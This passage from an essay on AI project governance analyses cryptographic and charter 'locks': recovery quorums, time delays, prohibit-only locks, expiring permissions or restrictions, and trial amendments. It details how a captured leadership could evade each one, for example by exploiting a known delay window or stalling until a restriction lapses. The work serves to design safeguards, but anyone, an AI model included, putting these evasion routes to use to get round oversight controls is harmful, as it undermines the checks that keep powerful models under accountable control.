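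A recovery group gives the leader a second group to corrupt. If the leader has a 10% chance of winning over each person, this adds about 0.006 percentage points to the risk of capture. If the chance is 30%, the total risk rises from 16% to 18%. A leader could also force a recovery by frightening or dismissing ordinary key holders until a friendlier recovery group took over. The charter can limit this by allowing the recovery group only to appoint new holders, not to release models. It could also add a waiting period in which any of the supposedly missing holders could cancel the recovery by signing with the old key.

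It is easier to limit a recovery group to changing the list of key holders when the key is used for signing than when it is used for decryption. A chip can reject the group's signature on any message that does anything else. But if the group holds a second set of shares in the key that decrypts the weights, it can read the weights directly.

**Time delays.** Under a time delay, a change to the lock takes effect only after a fixed period, during which others can object or prepare. A similar delay gave The DAO's investors time to recover their money. A captured leadership gains very little from the ability to make delayed changes if outsiders are watching and can act in time.

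A mandatory delay on rule changes also postpones honest corrections. If a wrong rule does its damage evenly over a year, a correction delayed by 30 days can still prevent about 92% of the damage. If the error is a security flaw that someone can exploit within a day, the correction may prevent none. Parity's library remained vulnerable while the company waited to include the recommended change in a regular update. A captured leadership that found a flaw in its own lock would know exactly how long it had to exploit the flaw. Publishing the planned fix might also reveal the flaw to the leadership.

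Requiring a delay before an emergency exception takes effect is a poor safeguard against abuse, because it most hurts people facing a genuine emergency, while a leader planning to seize control of the project can often wait. Designers can solve part of this problem by letting changes that tighten a rule take effect at once and delaying only those that loosen it.

A lock that only prohibits can block an action, such as a release or a training run, but cannot order one or destroy anything. If the lock misfires or its rule is wrong, the project loses time but keeps its model.

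A captured leadership can still do anything that the lock's designers did not think to forbid. For example, it can keep using models that the lock has already let through. This is the opposite fault from the blocked safety fix, where the lock forbade too much. The designers can reduce the gap by forbidding all large jobs except those on an approved list, but that list can also become outdated.

**Lapse to a safe state.** A lock can be built so that either a permission or a restriction expires unless people renew it, and the choice matters when they disagree. If the permission to run large jobs expires, as with the chip licences described earlier, a disagreement among the approvers leaves the project restricted. The leadership therefore gains nothing by stalling, although an approver can demand favours in return for renewing.

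If the restriction expires instead, a captured leadership only has to stall until the expiry date. Expiry therefore needs care in an interim treaty such as MacAskill's. If a lock expired with the treaty, up to five years after AGI arrives, the leaders would be free of its restrictions when their systems were most powerful. If the lock stayed in force until the members agreed on a replacement, one member that liked the old terms could keep them forever.

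A safe state is also hard to define for a model already in use. Stopping a training run does little harm, but stopping a model that runs hospital equipment might kill patients. The lapse could return the project to the last version the outside holders approved, but this fails if that version has the flaw.

| Remedy | Errors it handles best | What a captured leadership gains |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery quorum | Lost keys, missing holders | A second group to win over |
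| Time delay | Bad amendments, some coding errors | A known period in which to use a flaw |
| Lock that only prohibits | Wrong rules, false triggers | Everything the rule does not forbid |
| Permission lapses | Aged rules, holders who disagree | Little, unless it controls the approvers |
| Restriction lapses | Wrong or aged rules | Freedom on a fixed date |

None of these methods handles hostile key holders well, because the holders usually run the amendment process. Fixed terms help, with one holder's place opening each year and a different body filling each place. A holder who demanded bribes would then have a limited time to collect them. A leader who wanted to replace a majority of the five holders would have to control the appointments for three years, unless some holders were already loyal. The project would also have to refresh the key shares whenever a holder changed.

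Some corrections, including most changes to an alignment target, cannot wait for a new holder and cannot be classified as tightening or loosening. For these, a charter could allow a trial amendment. A simple majority of the holders could approve it at once, but it would expire after, say, 30 days unless a larger quorum confirmed it. The project would keep an encrypted copy of the old version so that it could restore it. If the amendment were a mistake, it would affect the public for 30 days. If a captured leadership had obtained the majority, it would have 30 days with a model trained to its own specification, so this remedy would be acceptable only while the project's models were too weak for a leader to seize lasting control in that time.
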